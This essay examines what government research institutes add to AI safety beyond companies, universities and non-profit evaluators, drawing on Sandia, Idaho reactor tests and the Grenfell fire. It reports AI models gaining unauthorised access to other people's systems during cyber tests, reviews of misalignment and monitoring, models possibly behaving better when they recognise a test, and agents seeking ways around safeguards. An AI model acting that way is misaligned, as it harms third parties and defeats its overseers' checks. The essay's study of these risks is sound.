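# What government research institutes can contribute to AI safety beyond labs and universities

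## What is a government research institute?

A government research institute is an organization that a government owns or mainly funds to do research for public purposes. It is not a university or a company, though either may run one under contract. Such institutes keep national time, test the strength of materials, maintain nuclear weapons and develop technology for industry. Since 2023, several governments have also had them work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, mainly by testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

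Most technical work on advanced AI happens outside government institutes. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the models and do much of the safety research on them. University groups also study the models, as do a few non-profit evaluators, which test AI systems but do not sell them. These organisations differ from a government institute in their ownership, funding, mission and users.

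| | Owner | Main source of money | Mission | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government research institute | The state, or a contractor acting for it | Public budgets, plus fees and contracts | A public task set by government | Ministries, regulators, industry, the public |
| AI company | Founders and investors | Investment and sales | Building and selling AI | Customers and shareholders |
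| University | Itself or the state | Teaching income and research grants | Teaching and new knowledge | Students, funders, other scholars |
| Non-profit evaluator | No owner; a board governs it | Donations, grants, some contracts | A cause its founders chose | Its board and donors |

The difference in the last column has the most effect on people's daily work. A university group can drop a line of research once it stops producing papers, but a national timekeeping laboratory has to keep providing the time, however dull the problem has become, because broadcasters, banks and power grids depend on the signal.

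Real institutes fit the table loosely, and official statisticians have had to draw sharper lines. The OECD's *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015), a chapter of the handbook that most rich countries use to count research spending, classifies a body first by whether it sells its output at an economically significant price. If it does, it normally counts as a business, even when the state owns it. If it doesn't, its class depends on whether government controls it. Universities are classed separately, whatever the result of either test. Control can be hard to judge because whoever sets a body's budget has some power over it, and in doubtful cases statisticians may go by the main source of funds. Oddly, the price test can put a state-owned laboratory that lives on fees and contracts in the same category as a car maker. Ownership and mission are a better guide to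 who can do public-interest work on AI.

### Four kinds of institute

A metrology institute is a country's national laboratory for the science of measurement. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900 with 22 scientists and engineers. According to NPL's *Corporate information* page, it is a public corporation belonging to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI, and carries out the national measurement strategy on the ministry's behalf. *NPL Management Limited annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026) shows revenue of £200.8 million for 2025 and an operating profit of only £0.4 million.

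NPL serves organisations that need measurements they can trust. Twenty public hospitals have used its audit of a radiotherapy technique that aims many fine beams at a small tumour. NPL measures the dose delivered and where it falls. It also runs a laboratory where telecoms operators and manufacturers can test the security of new equipment before it is used in British networks. In October 2025 it brought scientists and officials together to discuss how to measure the trustworthiness of AI. Although this was a meeting and not a testing service, AI testing needs similar skills, because a test result, like a measured radiation dose, is of little use unless someone can state how uncertain it is.

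An applied research institute develops technology with and for industry. Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) dates from 1976 and works on telecommunications, AI, media and electronic components. It had about 2,700 employees at the end of 2023, some 1,900 of them researchers, and a research budget of 560 million US dollars, according to *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, a profile on the website of the telecoms trade fair MWC Barcelona. ETRI is a non-profit body funded largely by the government, and it has an economic mission, which is to create core technologies and pass them on to firms. Its value to AI safety would be its engineers, who build systems as well as test them. Its closeness to industry could also be a weakness, since an institute that exists to help firms may be slow to embarrass them. ETRI's organisation chart lists Korea's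 AI Safety Institute as one of ETRI's units, alongside the laboratories for AI computing and telecommunications.

Sandia National Laboratories, in the United States, grew out of the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs. Keeping the American nuclear stockpile safe and effective is still the largest part of its work. It has about 16,300 staff, according to its *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026), which is six times as many as ETRI. The government owns the laboratory, but a subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, a branch of the Department of Energy. As of July 2026, the department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the present contract as ending on 30 April 2027. Stanford University and the University of California each run one of the other laboratories on that list.

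In American law, Sandia is a federally funded research and development center, a research body that the government funds and an outside contractor runs under a long-term agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires such a center to meet a special long-term need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The center gets deeper access than a normal contractor to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. Long agreements are meant to provide continuity, which helps attract good people. This arrangement is relevant to AI because a tester may need to see things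 that a company would never show a rival. It depends on enforcement, however, because the operator may be an industrial firm with its own interests.

The ministry that owns NPL also runs the UK AI Security Institute directly, without a contractor or separate corporation. The institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and non-profits. The institute tests leading models before and after release, does its own research on making AI safer, funds outside research, and reports its findings to ministers and allied governments. The government is the main user of its work, whereas NPL sells much of its own to outside customers. The institute is smaller than the older laboratories, with a budget about a third of NPL's revenue and less than a fiftieth of Sandia's budget.

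### Core and project funding

An institute receives core funding for its general mission, but has to win project funding contract by contract. Most institutes have both. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, received roughly $5.77 billion in fiscal year 2025. About 65 per cent came from the nuclear security agency and about 28 per cent from work for others, mostly the Department of Defense. Less than one per cent came from contracts with customers outside the federal government.

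The share of core funding matters because it determines who chooses the research. In 1996, to manage research by performance, Korea introduced a project-based system under which researchers or departments at public institutes secured their budgets by winning outside projects. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government-Funded Research Institutes to Move Away from Commissioned Research Structure* (2025), critics held that the system pushed institutes towards short commissions and away from research of their own choosing, and that the competition damaged both quality and independence. The OECD, reviewing Korea's research system, said more cautiously that project funding "may have contributed" to short-term priorities. The system affected ETRI more than most institutes. The science ministry identified it as an institute with a low share of core grants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Research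 Institutes in Science and Technology to Expand 'Stable Research Funding'*.

In July 2025 the Korean government said it would abolish the system, over five years at the 23 science and technology institutes. From 2027 core grants are to cover researchers' pay in full, and ministries will in principle stop placing new commissions with the institutes, except where an institute's participation is essential. Asia Business Daily reported these terms in *Government to Consolidate Payroll into Operating Expenses for Government-Funded Research Institutes*. By September 2026 officials were reorganising the institutes around "core missions" and had promised a longer-term roadmap for November, according to Money Today's *'PBS Abolition' Promise After One Year* (2026).

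It is too early to know whether the change will improve the research. An advantage of project funding is that somebody has to want the work enough to pay for it. Core funding protects work that has no customer yet, or whose likely customer would rather not know the results, as is the case for much safety testing. But core funding also leaves an institute more vulnerable if the one ministry that pays for it changes its mind.

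### Where AI safety institutes came from

An AI safety institute is a national body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The idea began in Britain, where the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, early access to new models. Around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its national measurement institute. Japan followed early in 2024, and in May of that year governments meeting in Seoul launched an international network of institutes. These institutes mostly test and advise. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) points out that they generally have no direct regulatory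 power, so they cannot forbid a company to release a model. The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI safety unit belongs to the office that implements its AI law.

AI safety institutes differ widely. Britain's, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a full government research institute with its own scientists, computers and research programme. Korea's is a unit of a much larger research institute. Others, as Japan's was at first, are small coordinating offices that bring together ministries, universities and outside experts but do little testing themselves. Some countries in the international network had no institute when Kore and Dhawan surveyed it. The number of AI safety institutes is therefore a poor guide to how many governments can examine a frontier model themselves.

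### How an institute tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. Another kind measures "uplift", the difference in results between people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without. A government worried that a novice might use AI to carry out a cyberattack learns more from an uplift test than from a quiz score. Evaluators also test agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take many steps on their own. They give the agent a goal and a contained computer environment, then record how far it gets and what it does on the way.

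Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red team might spend days rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that the system is secure, since a more patient or skilful attacker might still get through.

Ordinary evaluations also have weaknesses. Kore and Dhawan report that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticise them on two grounds: a developer can game a test by training the model on the test questions, and small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The UK government's institute keeps some details of its methods confidential to make gaming harder, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check its work.

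Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before the company releases it. Early testing gives the company a chance to fix faults before they reach the public, and gives the government some warning of what is coming. The usefulness of this access depends on its terms. A tester who has a few days with the finished product can learn less than one who has weeks, a version without the usual safeguards, and engineers available to answer questions. An institute with no legal power to demand access must negotiate these terms with the company.

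### Standards, certificates and regulations

A standard is a published, agreed document that sets out terms, methods or requirements. Some standards only fix vocabulary; others lay down how to measure something, how to manage a process, or how well a product must perform. Experts from companies, governments and universities usually write them in committees, and following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. (Metrologists also use the word for a physical reference, such as a clock against which they check other clocks.)

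A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular product or organisation meets a particular standard. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) itself has to undergo this kind of assessment. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which judges the competence of laboratories, assesses NPL against several international standards, including ISO 17025, which describes what a competent testing and calibration laboratory does. The assessors found that NPL meets that standard, and NPL reported no major failures in the cycle that ended in 2025.

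A regulation is a legal rule with a penalty for breaking it. It may require a company to follow a standard, hold a certificate or, more strictly, obtain a licence, which is official permission the company needs to sell the product. Only a body with legal powers can grant or refuse a licence.

A test by an AI safety institute is none of these. Kore and Dhawan note that the UK institute's evaluations do not aim to declare any system safe. The reason is partly legal and partly practical, since AI safety testing still lacks the established standards of good practice that anyone would need to certify a model.

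## What safety work do companies, universities and non-profits leave undone?

Companies, universities and non-profits already do much AI safety work, so a government institute is worth funding only if they leave something important undone. Economics offers a general reason to expect that they do, based on who pays for things that everyone can use.

### Shared tests as public goods

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid for it. A published method for testing AI models is nearly a public good. Once someone publishes a way to measure whether a model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack, every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing.

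Suppose a test suite costs £10 million to build and is worth £2 million to each of 12 developers, because it helps them find faults before their customers do. Its total value is £24 million, which is £14 million more than it costs, but a developer that built it alone would spend £10 million to gain £2 million. If six developers split the cost, each would pay about £1.67 million and come out £0.33 million ahead, while the six that stayed out would gain the full £2 million, so each developer has a reason to wait for others to pay.

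Economists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that firms do less research than would be good for society, because a firm captures only part of the value of what it discovers. The argument fits measurement methods well, because a method becomes more valuable as more people adopt it and can compare results.

Private companies could still fund the suite in this example, though. The 12 developers could sign a contract under which all of them pay or nobody does. Each would pay £0.83 million and gain £1.17 million, and none could do better by refusing, since a refusal would end the project. Or a commercial evaluator could build the suite, keep the questions secret and charge each developer £1 million for a test, which would bring in £12 million. Keeping the questions secret would also make the test harder to game.

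AI companies have run into trouble when they tried to exchange safety evidence privately, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote that sharing detailed information with competitors is difficult both socially and legally. Companies do publish papers and risk reports, and their researchers read those from other companies. But Cotra found that these documents seldom contain enough detail for a competitor to copy a safety practice and see whether it works. The field also has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

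Contracts between companies can't fund every test suite worth building. Suppose a different suite also costs £10 million, but is worth only £0.5 million to each developer and £20 million to the public, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Its total value is £26 million, but the developers together would pay at most £6 million. A government or donor that cares about the public benefit would have to provide the other £4 million. The case for public institutes therefore depends largely on how much AI safety testing is like this suite and how much is like the earlier one.

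### Companies testing their own models

A company knows its own model better than any outsider, and the risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives it good reason to look for faults. But it also stands to gain money and prestige from releasing the model. Even when everyone is honest, that interest can affect how hard people look, what they count as a problem and how they word the result. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warned that companies rushing to develop more capable AI can neglect protection against serious risks.

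Several examples come from Anthropic, partly because it has let outsiders read its internal documents. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

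In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound surer than it was.

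Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a third case. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to other people's systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

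Self-interest may not have caused these errors. A miscounted answer and an overlooked set of transcripts are ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic disclosed the overlooked transcripts voluntarily. But people are less likely to catch a mistake when the result suits them, and in each case an outside reader, or the prospect of one, helped reveal it.

### What universities have reason to do

Cotra argues that university researchers and other scientists outside the companies would probably balance safety and speed differently from company staff, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less from moving fast. These scientists currently struggle to take part because the companies have much more information.

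Academic careers reward new findings more than repeated testing. The first researcher to show that a model can hide its abilities gets a well-cited paper, but someone who runs the same test on the fortieth model gets very little credit, even if that is the result a regulator needs. The software behind a test also stops working unless somebody maintains it, which is hard when students graduate and grants run out. Few academics hold security clearances, and few can pay for large-scale computing or get access to a model before its release.

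These gaps result more from incentives and contracts than from a lack of ability. Some American universities run government laboratories under contracts that pay for a public mission. A government can get long-running work from a university if it funds maintenance as well as new research.

### Can independent evaluators fill the gap?

The arguments so far might justify independent evaluators without justifying government ones. Non-profits and commercial firms already do some of the work, and METR's record is the best evidence that they can do it well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part in the pilot study behind the report and gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information. Other evaluators are more specialised, such as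 Apollo Research, a London start-up that studies deception by AI models.

Companies are also starting to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

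METR's review of October 2026 predates those terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

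Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. It claims, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

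The reviewers' best guess was that the overall risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This frank review shows that a non-profit can criticise a company that controls its access. However, its finding of low risk will not stay reassuring for long, because it depends mostly on limited capabilities, which increase with each new model.

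In a second, much deeper METR project, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is only about half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

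The public can check much less of that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, but it was still willing to disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk had been low but says Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

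Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

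Much of this criticism applies to government evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute recruits from AI companies and has no legal power to demand access to a model. It does have a larger budget than METR, which makes it easier to hire more people, and it answers to a minister, which makes its warnings harder for a company to ignore. But if a government team replaced METR on the same voluntary terms, companies would keep much the same control over access.

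Commercial evaluators can grow faster than non-profits because they charge for their work. But if the company under test chooses and pays the tester, a lenient tester may win more business. Cotra proposes requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can spot the lenient ones. Evaluators can also make mistakes. The four incidents that Anthropic found all arose in tests built by the same outside partner, whose supposedly isolated environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Government testers have had incidents too, and the UK institute reported one in a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5.

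### The tasks that remain

Independent evaluators can thus do a large share of the testing, and probably most of the testing that companies want. But to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify some of that information, so independent evaluators can't easily get it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that national institutes can draw on national security information that AI companies lack. A government could clear a non-profit's staff to see such information, but officials would still have to decide what to share and check how the evaluator used it.

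The case for government is weaker for long-term upkeep, because a patient donor could pay for it. METR's October conclusion will need rechecking for each more capable model, preferably with methods that allow comparison with the previous model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Government has some experience with this kind of work. Brookings notes that the US standards institute, NIST, has evaluated facial recognition software since 2017, ranking the products that developers submit by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Ministries also lose interest in projects, so government's advantage depends on stable core funding.

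Private bodies find it harder to gain authority with other governments. According to CEPA, governments don't want to rely on companies' claims about their own models, or on classified American assessments. When Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, it allowed only one non-American body, the UK institute, to judge the model's safety. A non-profit can publish a report that any government can read, but it can't exchange intelligence with governments as an allied state can. But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

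That leaves the tests nobody will pay for, like the suite worth £0.5 million to each developer and £20 million to everyone else. The check on Anthropic's computing is a small real example, because the public would have learned something about the company's priorities but the company had little commercial reason to want the answer published. Donors already support some work of this kind, so a government institute would add most where a test is too expensive or runs too long for them to fund. The institute would need enough independence to choose such tests itself, since a ministry that hopes to attract AI companies may not want the results either.

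## What have government laboratories done for the safety of other technologies?

Governments have run safety laboratories for about a century, and some have produced results their own ministries didn't want. American laboratories have worked on accidental nuclear explosions, reactor meltdowns and weak encryption, and a British one worked on fires in buildings. All did technical work that private bodies had little reason or ability to do. Something also went wrong in each case, often between the laboratory and the people who had to act on its findings.

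### Nuclear weapons at Sandia

Crews of early American bombers kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives until shortly before use, so a crash was very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use, but their safety now depended on electrical switches. In one common design, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 28-volt signal from the aircraft turned the switch when the crew armed the bomb. A loose wire or a short circuit could supply the same voltage.

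In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. One came down by parachute, much as it would have in an attack. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch still in the "safe" position, kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

Officials disagreed about how small the risk of an accidental explosion had to be, and even about what they were measuring. Some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of an accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them. If each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding, the chance that at least one does is about one in a hundred.

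In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, set explicit numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by an expert panel, reprints his letter. The chance could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and no more than one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash. The United States has recorded 32 nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved one weapon exactly at Walske's limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000.

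Engineers can't demonstrate such a figure by testing whole weapons. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, they would need about three million trials without a failure, and each would destroy a weapon. Even then, the trials would cover only the kinds of accident that somebody had thought of. For these reasons Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concludes that safety has to be part of a weapon's design, since testing can't add it later.

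Sandia set up a safety department in the late 1960s, and its engineers began to study what fires and crashes did to components. They found that circuit boards could melt and make new connections, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact could force a switch closed. They displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials.

By 1972 Sandia had a design that dealt with these failures. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the explosion and creates an exclusion region, which stray electricity can't enter. The arming signal passes through the barrier at a strong link, a mechanical switch that opens the path only when it receives a complex pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part that fails early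 in an accident and without which the weapon can't explode. The weak link may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier and the strong link fail, so that in a fire the weapon stops working before it loses its protection.

Engineers reach Walske's figures by combining several such systems. If two systems each fail in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. Three would give one in a billion. Each system then needs only about 3,000 trials without a failure, which engineers can run on components. But this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If one accident in 10,000 disables both systems at once, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as designs become more complex.

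Probably no one else could have done this work. The weapons and many of the accident records were secret, nobody outside government would buy the result, and the military cared most that its weapons would work. In the late 1950s, the Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads because it was one more part that could fail in wartime.

Sandia could design safer weapons but couldn't make the armed services alter the ones they already had. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, formally recommended that the government retrofit or retire several older types. His colleague Bob Peurifoy argued for this for most of the next two decades. Some of the resistance came from Sandia's own managers, who worried that a retrofit would imply the laboratory's earlier work had been faulty. As late as 1990, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new system.

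The congressional panel found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade, and it partly blamed the way the government reviewed weapons. The military service that used a weapon chaired both groups that examined its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service, so criticizing the weapon could damage a member's career. The panel wanted separate red teams that reported directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also said that in any dispute, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claimed that a weapon was safe.

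No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but this is weak evidence for the new design, because the same was true before the first weapon with the full system entered service in 1977. The Air Force also stopped flying nuclear weapons on constant alert in 1968, which removed many opportunities for accidents. The burned components are better evidence because they showed how the older switches could fail.

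AI developers also combine safeguards, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and having a second model check its answers. Sandia's arithmetic shows how much this could help if the two safeguards failed independently, but the same trick may fool both models if they learned from similar data. Sandia's engineers could also rely on a metal melting at a known temperature, whereas nobody has found a property of neural networks that would reliably disable a model before its safeguards failed. An AI agent pursuing a goal might also look for ways around its safeguards, which a bomb doesn't do. The problem of retrofits applies more directly to AI. An AI safety institute can find a fault in a model that a company has already released, but it usually has no more power to order a recall than Sandia had.

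### Reactor cooling in Idaho

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to supply more water before the fuel melts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory, estimated what could happen if both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Its worst estimates were 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

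The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both licensed and promoted American reactors. *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of reactor regulation, reports that in the late 1960s the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems. These firms had little reason to look for reasons to doubt a product they were selling, and a university could hardly afford to build a reactor in order to break it. The AEC could afford to, and was building one, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), at its testing station in Idaho.

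Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, thought that emergency cooling should be reliable enough that fuel would never melt, and that research should concentrate on prevention. He also insisted on strict engineering standards for LOFT. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, explains the reasoning: an experiment with the wrong parts and materials would produce results that nobody could duplicate. The argument was sensible, but the standards delayed the project. The contractors couldn't get the main pump and heat exchangers on schedule, and the completion date slipped to 1971, then 1972, then 1973 and beyond.

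While they waited, scientists in Idaho used a much smaller rig called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch simulated core with electricity, let the water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency coolant. In tests early in 1971, steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The rig was too small and simple to prove that a commercial reactor would behave the same way. Still, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the safety margins assumed for commercial plants would have to come down. Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington for hearings held by the AEC. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the commission's interim cooling rules, and the tests supporting them, as not conservative enough.

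Researchers who disagreed with the AEC had reason to worry, because it also paid for their work. The Idaho history says the struggles over LOFT showed the site's scientists that they were losing their freedom to define their own research problems. *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety* (2010) blames Shaw for the end of the reactor chemistry division at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, after the division's staff argued for more safety research. The writer's father worked at Oak Ridge, and a family grievance isn't good evidence of Shaw's motives. But the post also quotes the Idaho history, in which Susan Stacy suggests that Shaw may have chosen to deal with the Idaho staff because they were "more vulnerable".

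In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a separate agency. The same officials no longer both promoted reactors and judged their safety. But the split may have weakened oversight of nuclear weapon safety. Gordon Moe, who led a review of nuclear weapon safety in 1988, thought that the old AEC had been strong enough to stand up to the military and that its successors were not.

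The LOFT test reactor finally lost its coolant with a working nuclear core in the late 1970s, and the emergency cooling worked. Time reported that the temperature jumped to 516°C, far below the melting point of the metal around the fuel, and soon fell to 149°C. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2 per cent of the output of a typical plant. He was right that one small reactor couldn't settle the question, but the regulator planned about 20 more tests under different conditions, and engineers could use the measurements to check their calculations for larger plants. The result was also more believable coming from the site that had raised the alarm than it would have been coming from the manufacturers.

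The Idaho engineers couldn't drain a commercial reactor as a test, but an AI institute with pre-deployment access can test the actual model that a company plans to sell. Much AI research uses small models, though, and its results may not hold for large ones, just as Semiscale's might not have held for a power station. Reactor engineers could at least use well-understood equations for heat and steam to estimate how a full-size reactor would behave. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that reactor engineers didn't face.

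The ministry that tests a country's AI models may also want its AI industry to grow, a conflict of interest much like the AEC's. But the AEC could refuse a licence, and it could tighten the rules for every reactor in the country when the evidence changed. A ministry without those powers may be just as conflicted and able to do much less for safety.

### Building fires in Britain

Separating a tester from a technology's promoters is of limited use if the tester comes to depend on the firms it tests. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) began in 1921 as a government body that studied and tested building methods and products. The government privatised it in 1997, but builders and officials continued to trust it as a leader in fire safety.

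On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and climbed the combustible panels and insulation that contractors had recently added. The fire killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) closely examined the work of the Building Research Establishment (BRE) over the preceding decades.

BRE had developed a useful fire test that manufacturers had little reason to create themselves. British guidance accepted cladding panels on tall buildings if their surface met a standard called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests. After a 1991 fire at Knowsley Heights, a tower block, BRE's scientists recognised that such tests couldn't show how a complete wall would burn, so they developed a large-scale test, which later became British Standard BS 8414. In December 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding should either be entirely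 non-combustible or pass the large-scale test. The government kept Class 0 and offered the large-scale test as an alternative.

According to the Inquiry, BRE never told the government that Class 0 was inadequate. In 2001 BRE tested aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type that contractors later put on Grenfell Tower, and the panels burned violently. BRE didn't explain the danger clearly, and the ministry neither published the result nor warned the industry.

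BRE was also careless. In a 2000 review for the ministry, its staff confused Class 0, which concerns the surface of a material, with a limit on whether the material burns. The scientist responsible for the project's technical accuracy told the Inquiry that she had checked the review mainly for editing and typing errors. The review also listed prices for panels with polyethylene cores, but none of the staff drew the obvious conclusion that British builders must be using them. A survey meant to find out what was on the country's tall buildings went to only 45 recipients, of whom 17 replied, four with nothing relevant.

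After a fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, BRE suggested to the local council that it use non-combustible materials wherever possible. BRE's report to the ministry left out this suggestion and any reference to Class 0. The Inquiry thought the omission of Class 0 was very likely deliberate, though it couldn't establish who was responsible or why.

BRE's dealings with manufacturers caused further problems. In May 2014 the insulation maker Celotex brought BRE a wall for the large-scale test, with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places to make sure it passed. BRE accepted the boards but didn't mention them in its report. Celotex then advertised the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall, although a BS 8414 result applies only to the exact wall tested. The Inquiry found BRE complicit in this scheme. It also found that senior BRE staff had advised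 Celotex and another manufacturer, Kingspan, on how to meet the test's criteria.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on privatisation. The historian Shane Ewen argues in *Grenfell inquiry* that BRE stopped being a custodian of public safety when it was sold in 1997. The Inquiry supports part of that argument, finding that after the sale the ministry asked BRE for a narrower range of advice and sometimes cut its investigations short. But the Inquiry dates BRE's poor work from 1991, six years before the sale. Privatisation probably increased the pressure to please customers, but public ownership hadn't kept the science rigorous.

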